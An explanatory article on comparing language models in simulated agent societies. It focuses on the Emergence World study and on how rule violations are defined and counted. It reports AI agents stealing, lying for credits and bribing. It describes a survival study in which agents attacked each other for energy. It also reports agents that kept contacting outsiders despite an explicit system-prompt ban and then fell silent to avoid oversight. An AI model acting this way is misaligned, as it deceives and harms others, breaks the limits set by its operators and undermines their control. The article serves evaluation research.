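# Comparing AI models' behaviour in shared simulated worlds: defining and counting violations, and separating the model from the setup

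## What is being compared when language models share a simulated world?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns text. Researchers can use one to control a character in a simulated town, market or game. They tell the model, in text, where the character is and what it can do, and software carries out the model's reply. Several such characters in one environment form a small society. Researchers now compare models by running the same environment with different models controlling the characters and counting how often the characters cooperate, steal, attack, lie or break rules.

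The interest is mostly practical. Companies are starting to deploy language models that act on people's behalf, and these will meet systems that other companies built. Safety tests have mainly covered a single exchange between one model and one human, a limitation that Vallinder and Hughes (2024) criticize in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Their example is a booking assistant that reserves tables at many restaurants and cancels most of them at the last minute. This serves the user well, but a test that covers only the user would miss the harm to the restaurants and the other diners. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) add in *Emergence World* that an operator does not control the other vendors' models that its own model will meet, and that testing a model in isolation cannot, by design, show what happens when they interact.

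### One turn of one agent

Emergence World, a simulated town from the company Emergence AI, is a convenient example of how these worlds work because its designers published the prompts. Each agent is one character in the town, and consists of a model run in a loop with a role, a memory and a set of tools (the actions the software lets it call).

At the start of an agent's turn, the harness, the software between the model and the world, assembles a system prompt from a database. The prompt gives the time and weather, the other residents' locations, and the agent's role, personality, relationships, stored memories, energy level and balance of credits, the town's currency. Energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. The harness sends the model this prompt with descriptions of the available tools. The model has to call a tool to do anything, even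 speak, and the harness discards any text it writes at the end instead. An agent short of credits could ask a neighbour for some, walk to another building, write in its diary, or call a tool named steal_compute_credits.

Suppose the model calls the last of these tools, which steals credits. The harness checks whether the target is close enough. If not, it blocks the call, whatever justification the model wrote. If the check passes, the thief takes up to ten credits, the software sends it home to hide, and the victim and any bystanders learn who did it. The log records the call with its context. The model can go on calling tools until it calls the one that ends its turn. By the next turn the database has changed, so the thief and the victim get different prompts.

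The model receives information about the simulated town only through a prompt, and the designers choose what goes into it. Their choices about memory can change how a character behaves. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a town called Smallville, whose harness scored every stored memory for recency, importance and relevance, then put the memories with the highest total scores into the prompt. The harness also had the model write occasional general conclusions from its memories, called reflections. Adding reflections changed a character's answer even though the model stayed the same. When a user asked the character Klaus whom he would choose to spend an hour with, he picked the dormitory neighbour he ran into most often when he had only raw memories, and a fellow researcher when he also had reflections.

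The model that answers the prompts is one of a simulated world's settings. In a single-model world, one model drives every agent, though each agent keeps its own prompt and memory. GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource they can exhaust, is an example. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes five agents per GovSim simulation, each running on its own instance of the same model. In a mixed world, different models drive different agents. Emergence World includes both kinds of world.

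Someone who compares two single-model worlds changes both the agent and everyone it meets, which affects what a count means. If thefts double in the second world, its model may be more inclined to steal, or it may be about as inclined as the first but quicker to retaliate, so that one early theft leads to a series of others.

### Six sources of behaviour

The number of thefts in a run (one execution of a world from start to finish) therefore depends on at least six things:

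behaviour = *f*(model, prompt and role, rules and incentives, harness, other agents, chance)

The middle four make up the setup. A design effect is a difference in measured behaviour that comes from the setup rather than the model.

The choice of model almost certainly matters. Vallinder and Hughes had societies of twelve agents play a donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and a partner receives double the amount. After twelve rounds the richer half survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten such generations, with the same instructions for every model, societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reached significantly higher average scores than societies of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than societies of GPT-4o agents. But results also varied between random seeds for societies running on the same model. A model samples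 its words, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Here, the strategies that the first generation happened to write shaped what later generations inherited, so chance differences can grow over a run instead of averaging out.

*Project Sid* (2024), from the company Altera, illustrates the other four sources. It put agents into the video game Minecraft and produced different behaviour without changing the model. In one experiment, villages of thirty agents differed only in the community goal written into their prompts. Some occupations, such as scout and strategist, appeared only in the village with a martial goal, and others, such as curator, only in the artistic one.

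A second experiment gave 25 agents a tax law and a vote on amending it, and added three agents who campaigned for or against taxation. Before any amendment, the agents paid about 20% of their possessions, as the law required. In a run with anti-tax campaigners, the vote cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. When Altera repeated the experiment with a constitution that nobody could amend, payments stayed the same. So the change in the law directly changed what the agents paid, while the other agents determined what the law became. Altera then stripped the harness down to a few basic modules, and payments rose after the vote whichever side the campaigners were on. With four simulations per condition, the exact sizes of these effects deserve little weight, but their direction depended on the harness, which makes it hard to infer from payment rates how law-abiding a model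 is.

The influences on an agent's behaviour interact, so no fixed share of that behaviour belongs to the model. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) gives the clearest figures, though for popularity rather than misconduct. Roytburg and Ippolito simulated 214 small social networks in which agents on different models posted and commented, and they rotated the models across personas, the identities written into the prompts. In networks with two models, the model accounted for 10.2% of the variation in comments per post and the persona for 8.6%. With four models, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%, but those networks were also larger and left out one of the five models under study, so the number of models was not the only difference. The choice of models made as much difference as their number. Among the two-model networks, excluding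 every run with GLM-4 reduced the model's share to 2.3%, while excluding every run with Magistral-Small raised it to 25.2%.

### Two questions that need different comparisons

Whether a comparison is fair depends on what the person making it wants to know. Suppose that in one month Ana and Ben, a taxi firm's two drivers, get nine and two speeding fines respectively. Ana works nights on an empty ring road, and Ben works days in the town centre.

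If the firm plans to keep the rota and wants to budget for next month's fines, nine and two are the right numbers to use, and correcting them for the roads would make the forecast worse. The same numbers are nearly useless for judging which driver is more inclined to speed, because the road may explain the whole gap. To find out, the firm would have to swap the shifts, preferably several times. Putting both drivers on the ring road for a month would help, but it would compare them only on that road at night, and Ben might be the faster driver there and the slower one everywhere else.

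Researchers may want to know how a model behaves in a particular deployment, or what it tends to do across setups. For the first question, the setup is part of the answer, so the simulation must resemble the real deployment, including the other agents. An invented town with a theft tool will rarely meet that condition for a customer-service system. For the second question, researchers have to vary the setup and see which differences persist. In Roytburg and Ippolito's rotation, for example, the same persona drew 11.5 comments per post on gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 on Magistral-Small, with every other assignment in the network unchanged.

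Emergence World keeps the setup identical across its worlds and changes only the model. This design can establish a difference between models in that one simulated town, but it doesn't show whether the difference would persist with different prompts, rules or neighbouring agents. Much of the disagreement about such studies is over whether their results would hold under those changes.

### Capability and propensity

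A third driver, whose van cannot go above the speed limit, will have no speeding fines, but that does not show he is careful. For models, the corresponding distinction is between capability (what a model can do) and propensity (how readily it does what it can do).

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. For a capability, they start from a standard model in the theory of testing:

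P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the capability, *b* the difficulty of the task, *a* a number that sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More capability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so they multiply two such curves:

P(success) ∝ σ(*a*(θ − *b*₁)) · σ(*a*(*b*₂ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ lies between the limits *b*₁ and *b*₂. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A very cautious chooser takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500. Both options are worth less on average, though either chooser may be able to calculate this.

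Test results can conflate capability and propensity. A model that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate may fail a persuasion task and look incapable. A system that can assign staff productively may do it badly because of a bias about age or gender. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that existing measures of propensity often mix in capability when the test situations vary in difficulty, and that they reduce behaviour to one score, which then depends on the mix of situations in the test. They therefore used easy questions, so that ability would not limit the answers.

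Mistaking inability for restraint is a serious problem in a simulated world, because even a theft takes some competence. The agent has to stay alive, find a victim, walk over and make a valid tool call. In Emergence World, the agents on GPT-5-mini committed few crimes, but they also cast no votes and all died before the end, so their low count is weak evidence of restraint. Researchers could separate inability from restraint by first instructing each model's agents to steal and checking that they succeed.

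### History: from believable characters to rival models

Simulated societies were in use before anyone used them to compare language models. In 2021 Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues published *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, which introduced over 80 test scenarios for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, without language. Because one agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment, they built each test from a simulated physical world and a population of unfamiliar agents, and scored only the agents under test. They had in mind a maker of self-driving cars that cannot know whether its cars will be the majority on the road or a small minority among human drivers and competitors' cars. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) expanded the set to more than 250 scenarios.

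In 2023, Smallville introduced language models for a different purpose. Park and colleagues wanted characters that behaved believably, for use in games, prototyping and testing social science theories. All 25 agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo because access to GPT-4 was still by invitation only. In the best-known result, one character's prompt gave her the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, word spread, and five agents turned up at the right time. The experiments kept the model fixed and compared versions of the harness with and without reflection or planning. However, Park and colleagues attributed the characters' stiff, formal way of talking to the model's training. Project Sid took a similar approach in 2024 with societies of ten to over a thousand agents, again to see what an architecture could do.

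Researchers began testing the models themselves at about the same time. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), the paper that introduced GovSim, ran fifteen models through its resource-sharing scenarios and found that all but the most powerful failed to sustain the resource. The highest survival rate was below 54%. Vallinder and Hughes then tested models from three vendors in the donor game. They said they wanted to learn about future deployments of the agents themselves, not to model people, and they expected agents on different models to meet in those deployments. But each of their societies, like each of GovSim's, contained only one model. By 2026, both Emergence World and Roytburg and Ippolito's networks had put models from several vendors into the same population.

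This changed how results could be interpreted. Klaus's choice of a different companion was a finding about memory software. But a count of thefts in a town that runs on one company's model looks like a finding about that company's product, even when the prompt, the rules or the neighbours caused the thefts.

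## What did the Emergence World study do and report?

Emergence World comes from Emergence AI, a New York company that builds autonomous agents for businesses. In the Journal du Net interview *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), Nitta, the company's CEO, says it wanted to know whether a system built only on language models can run on its own for a long time and pursue its goals while keeping to the rules. The company announced its first results in May 2026, and a paper by six of its staff followed.

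### Five copies of one town

The company started five copies of the town on 29 March 2026, each with ten agents, and planned to run them for 15 days. Four copies each used a single model for all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, Gemini 3 Flash from Google and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI. The fifth mixed the models, with three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. Every copy had the same ten characters in the same roles; Flora, for example, was always the resource strategist.

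The town has more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. About 30 tools, such as those for walking, messaging and saving memories, are always available. The harness offers another 40 or so when an agent's recent reasoning suggests they are relevant. The rest are available only in certain circumstances, and often only in certain places. For example, an agent has to go to the police station to file a complaint and to the library to do research. So the agents have to explore to find out what they can do. They also get real weather and news from New York and can search the internet.

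Each agent started with three credits. To earn more, it could present its recent achievements at a monument called Victory Arch, where the other agents voted on who deserved a grant. An agent could die only if it ran out of energy or the others voted to remove it.

The agents could also change the town's rules. A proposal needed 70% approval to pass, which in a town of ten meant the proposer and six others. A separate language model, invisible to the residents, then carried out the decision, for example by amending the constitution, adding a tool or removing an agent. In the Claude world, the agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents and a rule that public research claims had to be testable.

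### The results

Akkil and colleagues scored each world on eleven indicators: survival, crime, voting, the places agents visited, the tools they used, public writing, relationships, the economy, new constitutional articles, soft violations (misconduct through speech, such as lying) and new tools. The table gives the results that drew the most attention. Its crime totals come from their announcement. The paper defines a crime as a successful punch, theft or arson, and its breakdown gives 237 crimes in the mixed world, compared with 352 in the announcement.

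| World | Agents alive at the end | Headline crimes | Voting | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10, after about four days | 183 | Few proposals | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10, within seven days | 2 | No votes | 0 |
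| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | Most votes of any world, about 55% in favour | 15 |

Worlds with more crime did not always have more deaths. Every agent survived in the Gemini world, which had the most crimes, but all of them died in the GPT-5-mini world despite almost no crime. In the first 90 minutes of the Grok world, one agent punched another, who hit back, and a third stole credits. All ten agents in that world died, but the 183 crimes there do not by themselves explain the deaths, because a punch cannot kill an agent outright.

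Crimes in the mixed world rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest in the paper that the population may have developed some restraint. In the announcement, however, they date the levelling-off to the deaths of seven agents, and those deaths are a simpler explanation.

The worlds rank differently on each indicator. The Claude world's 98% approval rate falls in a range that the paper calls "rubber-stamp", because almost nobody voted against anything. The mixed world ended with only three agents, yet its population had visited every building and used the widest range of tools. When the company checked suspected lies against its records, it confirmed the most deception in the Claude world, with 18 cases of an agent claiming to be poor while it still had credits.

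Akkil and colleagues also labelled the state each world ended in, but the labels are loose. They called the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction without governance", although their definition of that label requires an intact population and all ten agents had died. Their definition of "collapse" covers any world that loses more than half its agents early, so it would fit both the GPT-5-mini world and the mixed one. The five worlds received five different labels, which can't support the paper's claim that outcomes cluster around a few distinct end states.

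### The case for long runs

Akkil and colleagues' main argument is that operators need to know how agents behave over long periods, and whether the first few days predict the rest. Most tests of agents last minutes or hours, but companies want to leave agents running for weeks. Over weeks, an agent's memory fills up with its own earlier conclusions and the other agents react to what it does, so a small tendency can grow into a large one. Having a person check every action would slow the system to human speed and remove much of the reason for using it.

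Some of the results support them. The company had an LLM judge (a language model used to label logged actions) review everything the agents did. It flagged nothing in the Claude world for the first nine days, then 29 actions from the tenth day on, all of which a one-week test would have missed. Some of the more constructive behaviour also came late. On the twelfth day, an agent in the mixed world published a statistical analysis of its neighbours' conduct, with four predictions it registered in advance.

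A week would probably have been enough, however, to tell these towns apart by crime. The Grok agents were fighting on the first day, and Akkil and colleagues report that the worlds' crime curves separated within the first week, by which time their outcomes were more or less settled. The second week mattered mainly for less obvious misconduct. Akkil and colleagues therefore think that early data could warn an operator of trouble ahead. They may be right, but they only looked back at runs whose endings they already knew, and testing the idea would mean making predictions about new runs.

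### "Claude was the safest"

Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, reported the study for Fortune before the paper was released. Angelo gives the models' exact versions but doesn't mention that each figure comes from a single run, or that most of the models were their makers' cheaper ones. Donmez (2026), in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*, wrote that Claude was the only model to keep all ten agents and record zero crimes. Only Claude did both, but a reader could easily miss that the Gemini world also kept all ten agents.

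Early reports were also based on less information. In June the public repository of Akkil and colleagues still listed nine indicators, none of which covered lying, so "safest" in those reports meant few crimes and no deaths. The audit that found the most confirmed deception in the Claude world came out later, with the paper.

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times but published one representative run of each. They say that each world's general character stayed the same across runs while the numbers varied, and they make no statistical claims about how the models rank. They ask readers to treat the findings as illustrations, not as causal claims about the models. They plan to vary the roles and the number of agents in future work.

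The Emergence World researchers say they chose "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" models to save money, and that the flagships might behave differently. They therefore regard the comparison as one between models of similar cost. But those names cover only three of the four models. The fourth is Claude Sonnet, and Anthropic sells a cheaper line, Haiku, so the Claude agents may have had a stronger model than the rest.

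One sentence in the paper's definition of the crime indicator conflicts with these caveats. Akkil and colleagues write that a high count under identical rules shows a propensity for coercion "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". This does not follow, because the thefts and fires may depend on the town's prompts or rules as well as on the model. If ten restaurant guests eat the same satay and only one falls ill, there is probably something different about that guest, such as a peanut allergy, but the guest would not have fallen ill without peanuts in the sauce.

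The sentence also contradicts the paper's main conclusion that an agent's safety depends partly on the agents around it. For example, agents running on Grok broke rules about a tenth as often in the mixed world as in the world with only Grok agents. The limitations section describes more accurately what the study supports.

In public, the company drew a much broader lesson. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* quotes Nitta as calling it "a fundamentally flawed approach" to rely on language-model agents alone. He wants a separate safety layer based on formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system cannot do certain things. The paper gives a sensible argument for this: a check in the software blocks a forbidden action whatever the model writes, while an instruction works only if the model follows it. But that argument doesn't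 depend on the agents having committed crimes. None of the five worlds had a formally verified safety layer, so the study provides no evidence on how much one would help. The company also builds agent systems for businesses, so it has a commercial interest in how those businesses think about the problem.

### What outsiders can check

Akkil and colleagues say they are releasing the prompts, the configuration and the logs of the representative runs. In June their repository still listed the record of tool calls as "coming soon". The licence allows only non-commercial research and forbids using the data to train or benchmark models commercially. Even with the complete logs of the representative runs, an outsider could count the crimes in them again but couldn't see how much the totals varied from run to run.

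The study has not been peer reviewed, so for now readers have to rely on the company's own checks. A lack of review does not make a study unsound, though a writer at Pajiba suggested that it could "technically invalidate the results". No outside group appears to have published a replication or reanalysis by early October 2026. An exact replication would be difficult because the agents were reading that spring's news and vendors retire old models. The platform can run with the live news and weather switched off, which would make later experiments easier to repeat.

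### The second season

All four models now have successors, and the company has run the simulated town again with newer models. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes eight worlds that started on 29 June 2026 with the same ten characters. Seven used one model each: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth used a mix of models. Most of the worlds ran for 16 days.

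This time the company also staged attacks on the agents. From the fourth day it sent them phishing messages that offered free credits. On the tenth day it forged a town hall notice saying that human lawmakers were planning to shut down their world. On the thirteenth day it introduced a search tool that let the agents read one another's private diaries, and told them the tool came from a hack.

The company released the results on 15 September. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents accepted false information from one another without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. According to Inc. Russia, agents in all seven worlds that faced the phishing recognised it and warned the others, but some still interacted with the malicious material. Agents in every world began to act on the forged notice before checking it.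 Several agents in the DeepSeek world published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, while a correction in the Claude world took two days.

Agents in the Claude world decided that their economy needed contact with people outside the simulation, so they set up public channels and got replies from four real people. They continued through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the system prompt. When the company finally cut off outside contact, they took a collective vow of silence, and the number of messages between them fell by about 81%. This was unexpected, given that Claude had been described as the safest in May. Nitta was surprised by the models in general, and told La Nación in *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* that the company had assumed more capable models would be safer.

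The two seasons can't be compared directly because both the models and the setup changed. In the first season, stealing had its own tool, while in the second it was a mode of the money-transfer tool. The first season's prompt included a warning that an agent would die if its energy reached zero, but in the second season the software deleted an agent only after it had spent 24 hours at zero. Anthropic's entry also moved up from Sonnet to Opus, while Google's was still a Flash model.

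Even so, the second season gives some idea of which findings might last. The GPT-5.5 world did not die out in the first week as the GPT-5-mini world had, so it would be a mistake to treat the earlier collapse as typical of OpenAI's models. The Grok world ended on the fourth day again, this time because all ten agents ran out of energy. Two early collapses with two versions of Grok make chance a less likely explanation. But both happened in the same company's town with the same ten characters, so Grok models may be bad at surviving in general or only in this setup.

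## What should count as a violation?

Emergence World's crime totals depend on how the company defined a crime. A violation is an act that breaches a stated norm (a standard of conduct that applies to the agents) under a written definition. A researcher who compares models by their violations therefore has to choose the norms and write the definitions. It is best to do both before the run, because someone who has seen the log may define violations in whatever way gives the most striking result.

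### Where the norms come from

Norms for a simulated town can come from its designers, from the agents, or from law and morality outside it. In Emergence World, the designers told every agent that theft was illegal. The agents in the Claude world then passed rules of their own, such as the one on testable research claims. Most readers would think it wrong to lie to a neighbour for money, even if the town had no rule against it.

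An act can breach a norm from one of these sources without breaching any from the others. For example, the agents can vote to remove a resident, who then dies. The town's procedures allow this, and the study's indicators count the votes as participation in government. A punch counts as a crime, although it does far less harm and most people would consider it less serious than the removal.

The choice of source can also change the verdict on a whole world. Each town started with a five-article constitution written by the designers. Article 2 requires every agent to take part in town proposals and calls "silence or non-participation" a violation of civic duty. The ten GPT-5-mini agents never voted, so under Article 2 they all broke the constitution, even though their world recorded only two crimes. But Article 3 says "silence is permitted", so perhaps none of them did. A researcher would have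 to decide which article prevails before counting violations.

The designers' rules are useful for comparing models because they are the same in every world at the start, while the agents' own rules soon diverge. The Claude agents ended up with far more rules to break than the Grok agents, who never added an article. Akkil and colleagues counted the new articles but did not measure whether the agents obeyed them. Measuring this would help show whether a society of agents keeps its own laws, but it would not show which model misbehaves most.

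### Turning a ban into a definition

A ban such as "no stealing" leaves a lot unspecified. Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995) provides a method for analysing the rules people live by, which also works for simulated towns. It splits a rule into who it applies to, what act it covers, whether that act is required, forbidden or allowed, when the rule applies, and what happens if someone breaks it (the "or else"). A later version, the *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020), also separates out the object, the person or thing the act affects. If a rule states no condition, the codebook treats it as applying "under all conditions".

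Some rules don't need every part. *IG Parser* (2025), which describes software for this kind of analysis, gives the example that drivers must halt when the traffic light is red. This rule has no object and no "or else", but an observer at the junction could still apply it.

The table breaks down Emergence World's ban on theft this way. The middle column draws on the agents' prompt and the description of the theft tool.

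| Part | What the designers wrote | What a definition could say |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "You", meaning every agent | Every agent, even one acting on another's orders |
| Must or must not | An agent "can" steal, but it is "not recommended" and "illegal" | Must not |
| What act | "Steal" | Take without the owner's consent |
| Object | Another agent's credits | Any number of another agent's credits |
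| When | No condition | Always, even if the thief is about to die or the victim is a thief |
| Or else | Damaged relationships if caught | The same penalty, or lack of one, in every world at the start |

The act matters most here. If an agent hands over a credit because a neighbour lied about being poor, it is unclear whether the agent consented. The company's audit recorded the Claude world's 18 confirmed lies of this kind as deception. If theft included fraud, each of those lies that brought in a credit would be a property crime, and the Claude world's headline figure might no longer be zero.

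Crawford and Ostrom reserve the word "rule" for statements that include an "or else", and call those without one "norms". *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) objects that little else separates the two, and that one can always assume some consequence, except in mere routine. The choice of label doesn't affect a count of violations, but the consequence does matter, because agents in a world that punishes theft have a reason not to steal that agents in other worlds lack.

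Conditions need care too. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) offers a notation in which a designer writes each conditional norm explicitly:

**F**(*a* | *c*): act *a* is forbidden given condition *c*

If *a* is taking credits and *c* is the absence of consent, the software can derive a plain ban, F*a*, whenever *c* holds. The paper rejects the simpler approach of writing the norm as an ordinary logical "if … then", because such a statement is true whenever its first half is false. "If this agent steals, it must steal again" would then be true of every agent that never steals.

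### Emergence World's own definitions

The study measures misconduct in two ways. Indicator M2, the crime count, covers successful punches, thefts and arson. M10 covers soft violations, which Akkil and colleagues define as morally questionable acts that break no explicit prohibition and are carried out through ordinary speech. These definitions combine two separate questions, whether a rule forbids the act and whether the act uses a dedicated tool.

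M2 leaves out intimidation, although it has its own tool, so the log records it as clearly as a punch. The paper lists that tool as "violation-capable", and the LLM judge's instructions classify intimidation as violence. The published total of 237 violations also includes at least one act of intimidation. The breakdown of the mixed world lists three violations by Kade, an agent running on Claude, and the paper's account of the episode shows that they were two thefts and one act of intimidation. The total includes 158 acts that were neither theft nor arson, and a reader can't tell how many of them were punches.

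Akkil and colleagues treat lying even less consistently. In describing the setup, they say they gave every agent explicit prohibitions on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. But in defining M10 they treat deception as breaking no explicit rule, while in their instructions to the LLM judge they list it as a breach of the world's "explicit rules".

The rules as reproduced don't support the claim that lying was banned. The five articles deal with amendments, civic participation, contribution, identity and the economy, and none of them forbids theft, arson or lying. The bans on theft and violence are in notes within the prompt and in the tool descriptions, and the ban on arson is only in a tool description. None of these texts forbids lying or hoarding. Without a ban on lying, M10 measures how honest the agents are when nobody has told them to be, rather than how well they obey a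 rule.

A clearer scheme would use "hard" and "soft" to describe only the evidence. A hard violation is carried out through a dedicated tool and leaves a record, while a soft one has to be inferred from what an agent said. The definition would state separately which norm forbids the act. Intimidation would be hard and lying would be soft, whether or not a norm forbade them.

Akkil and colleagues also set aside 11 flagged actions in the Claude world that belonged to two declared experiments, and reported them separately, which seems right. In one experiment, an agent told another to publish a false claim so they could see how the population responded. The world's articles rewarded this kind of testing, so the experiments complied with the agents' norms while deceiving the other residents. Even when an experiment is declared, the people who read the false claim aren't told that it is false,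 and human researchers who deceive their subjects normally need approval from an ethics board. But adding the 11 to the 18 lies about poverty would combine planned studies and attempts to get money in one total.

### Labelled harms and a single forbidden act

Other researchers have defined violations quite differently. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, uses moral standards from outside the game. It has 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes, and the available actions are labelled in advance for thirteen kinds of ethical violation. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the questions that the annotators answered. Deception includes white lies and lying by omission, vandalism includes littering, and manipulation includes blackmail and bribery. The last item on the list covers any other breach of the rules,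 laws or conventions of the game's setting.

*AI Deception* (2023) reports that, in the original study, agents trained only to reach the games' goals were the best at reaching them and also behaved unethically most often. Mujtaba and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten of the games. On a scale of overall violations where an agent choosing at random scores 100, an agent trained for points scored 162. An agent on the language model LLaMA 2 7B scored 104, or 97 when its prompt encouraged ethical behaviour. The overall score hides differences between categories. The LLaMA agent without that encouragement scored 81 for killing and 107 for deception.

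Labels of this kind can cover far more than a few crime tools, and they apply the same questions to every game. But they take little account of what the player is supposed to do. In *Undercover Agent*, one of the ten games, playing well requires spying or lying. Some violations may also be hard to avoid. An agent that could see the labels and tried to minimise killing still scored 30 for killing.

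*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) takes the opposite approach and counts only one act as a transgression in its simulation, DECIDE-SIM. Four agents running on the same model try to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They may draw on a shared battery or take ten units at a time from a city grid, but the prompt includes a warning that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that using it harms people and "is a major ethical violation". In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, this definition specifies the actor, the ban, the act and the object, and lacks only a penalty.

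Mohammadi and Yavari tested eleven models at three levels of resources, with ten runs of each combination. At the lowest level, the four agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash tapped the grid an average of 36.0 times per run, out of at most 52 turns between them. Agents on GPT-4o-mini did so 8.4 times and those on Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.1 times. Need doesn't explain the high figures, because the Gemini agents still tapped the grid 24.7 times when each started with 30 units, more than twice what it needed to survive.

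The ban was so clear that it is hard to dispute that these were violations. But the count leaves out harm that agents do by permitted means. At the lowest level, the battery held just enough for all four agents to survive if they shared it equally. Only 45% of the Claude 3.5 Haiku agents survived, although the published averages imply that they used almost all of the battery. Some must have taken more than an equal share while others died. Mohammadi and Yavari classify the model as ethical, which is correct by their definition, but it would have done much worse if taking another agent's share of a scarce supply had also counted as a violation.

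### Borderline acts

M2 excludes failed attempts. This makes sense for measuring harm, but an agent that keeps trying to rob neighbours who are out of reach may be as willing to steal as one that succeeds. In the Grok world, the audit found five offers of bribes and about 25 offers to buy votes. None of the bribes went through, and across all five worlds only two vote-buying deals did. In English law, offering a bribe is a crime even if the other person refuses, so the Grok world had five cases of bribery by that standard and none under M2. Researchers should report attempts and completed acts separately.

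If an agent threatens a neighbour and then hits him, that could count as one violation or two. MACHIAVELLI's annotators marked "intending harm" only when the harm had not occurred, which avoids double counting but leaves no record that a threat came first. It would be better to record a threat as a separate act and link it to any attack that follows.

Many definitions depend on an agent's intent, which nobody can observe directly, but a researcher can check what information the agent had. In the Grok world, the agent Mira held about 15 credits while telling others that it was dying and needed one. The auditors checked that it had kept this up long enough to rule out an outdated balance in its prompt. The case of Genome, an agent in the mixed world, is harder to judge. Two seconds after its transfer of a credit failed, Genome announced that it had sent the credit. The audit treated this as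 deception, but it could have been a mistake. A workable definition of lying would require that the agent's prompt or a tool result had already contradicted the claim.

Retaliation can explain an act without excusing it, so the simplest solution is to count retaliatory acts as violations and tag them as retaliation. When one Grok agent punched another and the victim hit back, both punches caused harm. Kade's two thefts were also retaliation, against an agent that had burned Kade's home. If such acts weren't counted, two agents could feud indefinitely and only the first act would be a violation. Counting them without the tag would hide who started the feud.

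Consent can make a violent act innocent, as in a boxing match, and a lack of consent can make an otherwise innocent act a violation. Emergence World's prompt urges agents to hug, kiss and flirt, and the only condition the published catalogue lists for a hug is that the agents are in the same place. M2 does not count an unwanted kiss, which would be an assault in many countries.

An omission can count as a violation only if the agent had a duty to act. *Survival Games* (2025), which places a robot run by a language model with two simulated humans and limited food, lists neglect as unethical behaviour alongside theft and deception. Counting neglect is reasonable where one agent could easily keep another alive. But without a stated duty and a deadline, every agent would constantly be in violation for all the help it was not giving.

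Another objection is that stealing in a game may be a legitimate move, like bluffing in poker. That depends on whether the designers clearly banned the act. Emergence World's prompt lists punching and intimidating among the ways to restore an agent's "influence", then adds that physical violence is criminal. The arson tool's description calls arson an extreme crime but tells agents to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which an agent out for revenge could reasonably read as permission.

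Some evidence suggests that models don't treat attacks simply as game moves. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes trials in which two agents were running out of energy and one could attack the other to take its remaining energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials under the default prompt but in 16.7% under a prompt that presented the situation as a game. If GPT-4o had attacked just because it saw the situation as a game, we would expect the game prompt to produce more attacks. But the percentages are consistent with only six trials per prompt, so this is weak evidence.

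Finally, the rules can change during a run. In Project Sid, the Minecraft experiment, agents paid less tax after voting to cut the rate. Before the vote, the lower payment would have been tax evasion. An act should therefore count as a violation only if it broke the rules in force at the time. Researchers need a dated record of those rules, since agents are not reliable sources on which rules apply. One agent in the mixed world announced that "Article 15 is ACTIVE" when the town had rejected it. To keep worlds comparable, researchers can publish a second count under the starting rules.

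### Using real law

A researcher could ask whether an act would be illegal if a human did it, instead of writing norms for the simulation. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a Fordham Law Review article, argues that AI agents in high-stakes roles, such as government work, should refuse to break human laws even when the person they serve tells them to. Current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, whereas legal scholars used to assume that making AI follow the law would mean translating a few laws into computer code.

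Law is an attractive standard, partly because it already deals with attempts, self-defence and consent in some detail. In a democracy, it also has a legitimacy that a company's list of forbidden acts lacks. And an operator whose system defrauds a customer will have to answer to a court, even if the system prompt allowed the fraud.

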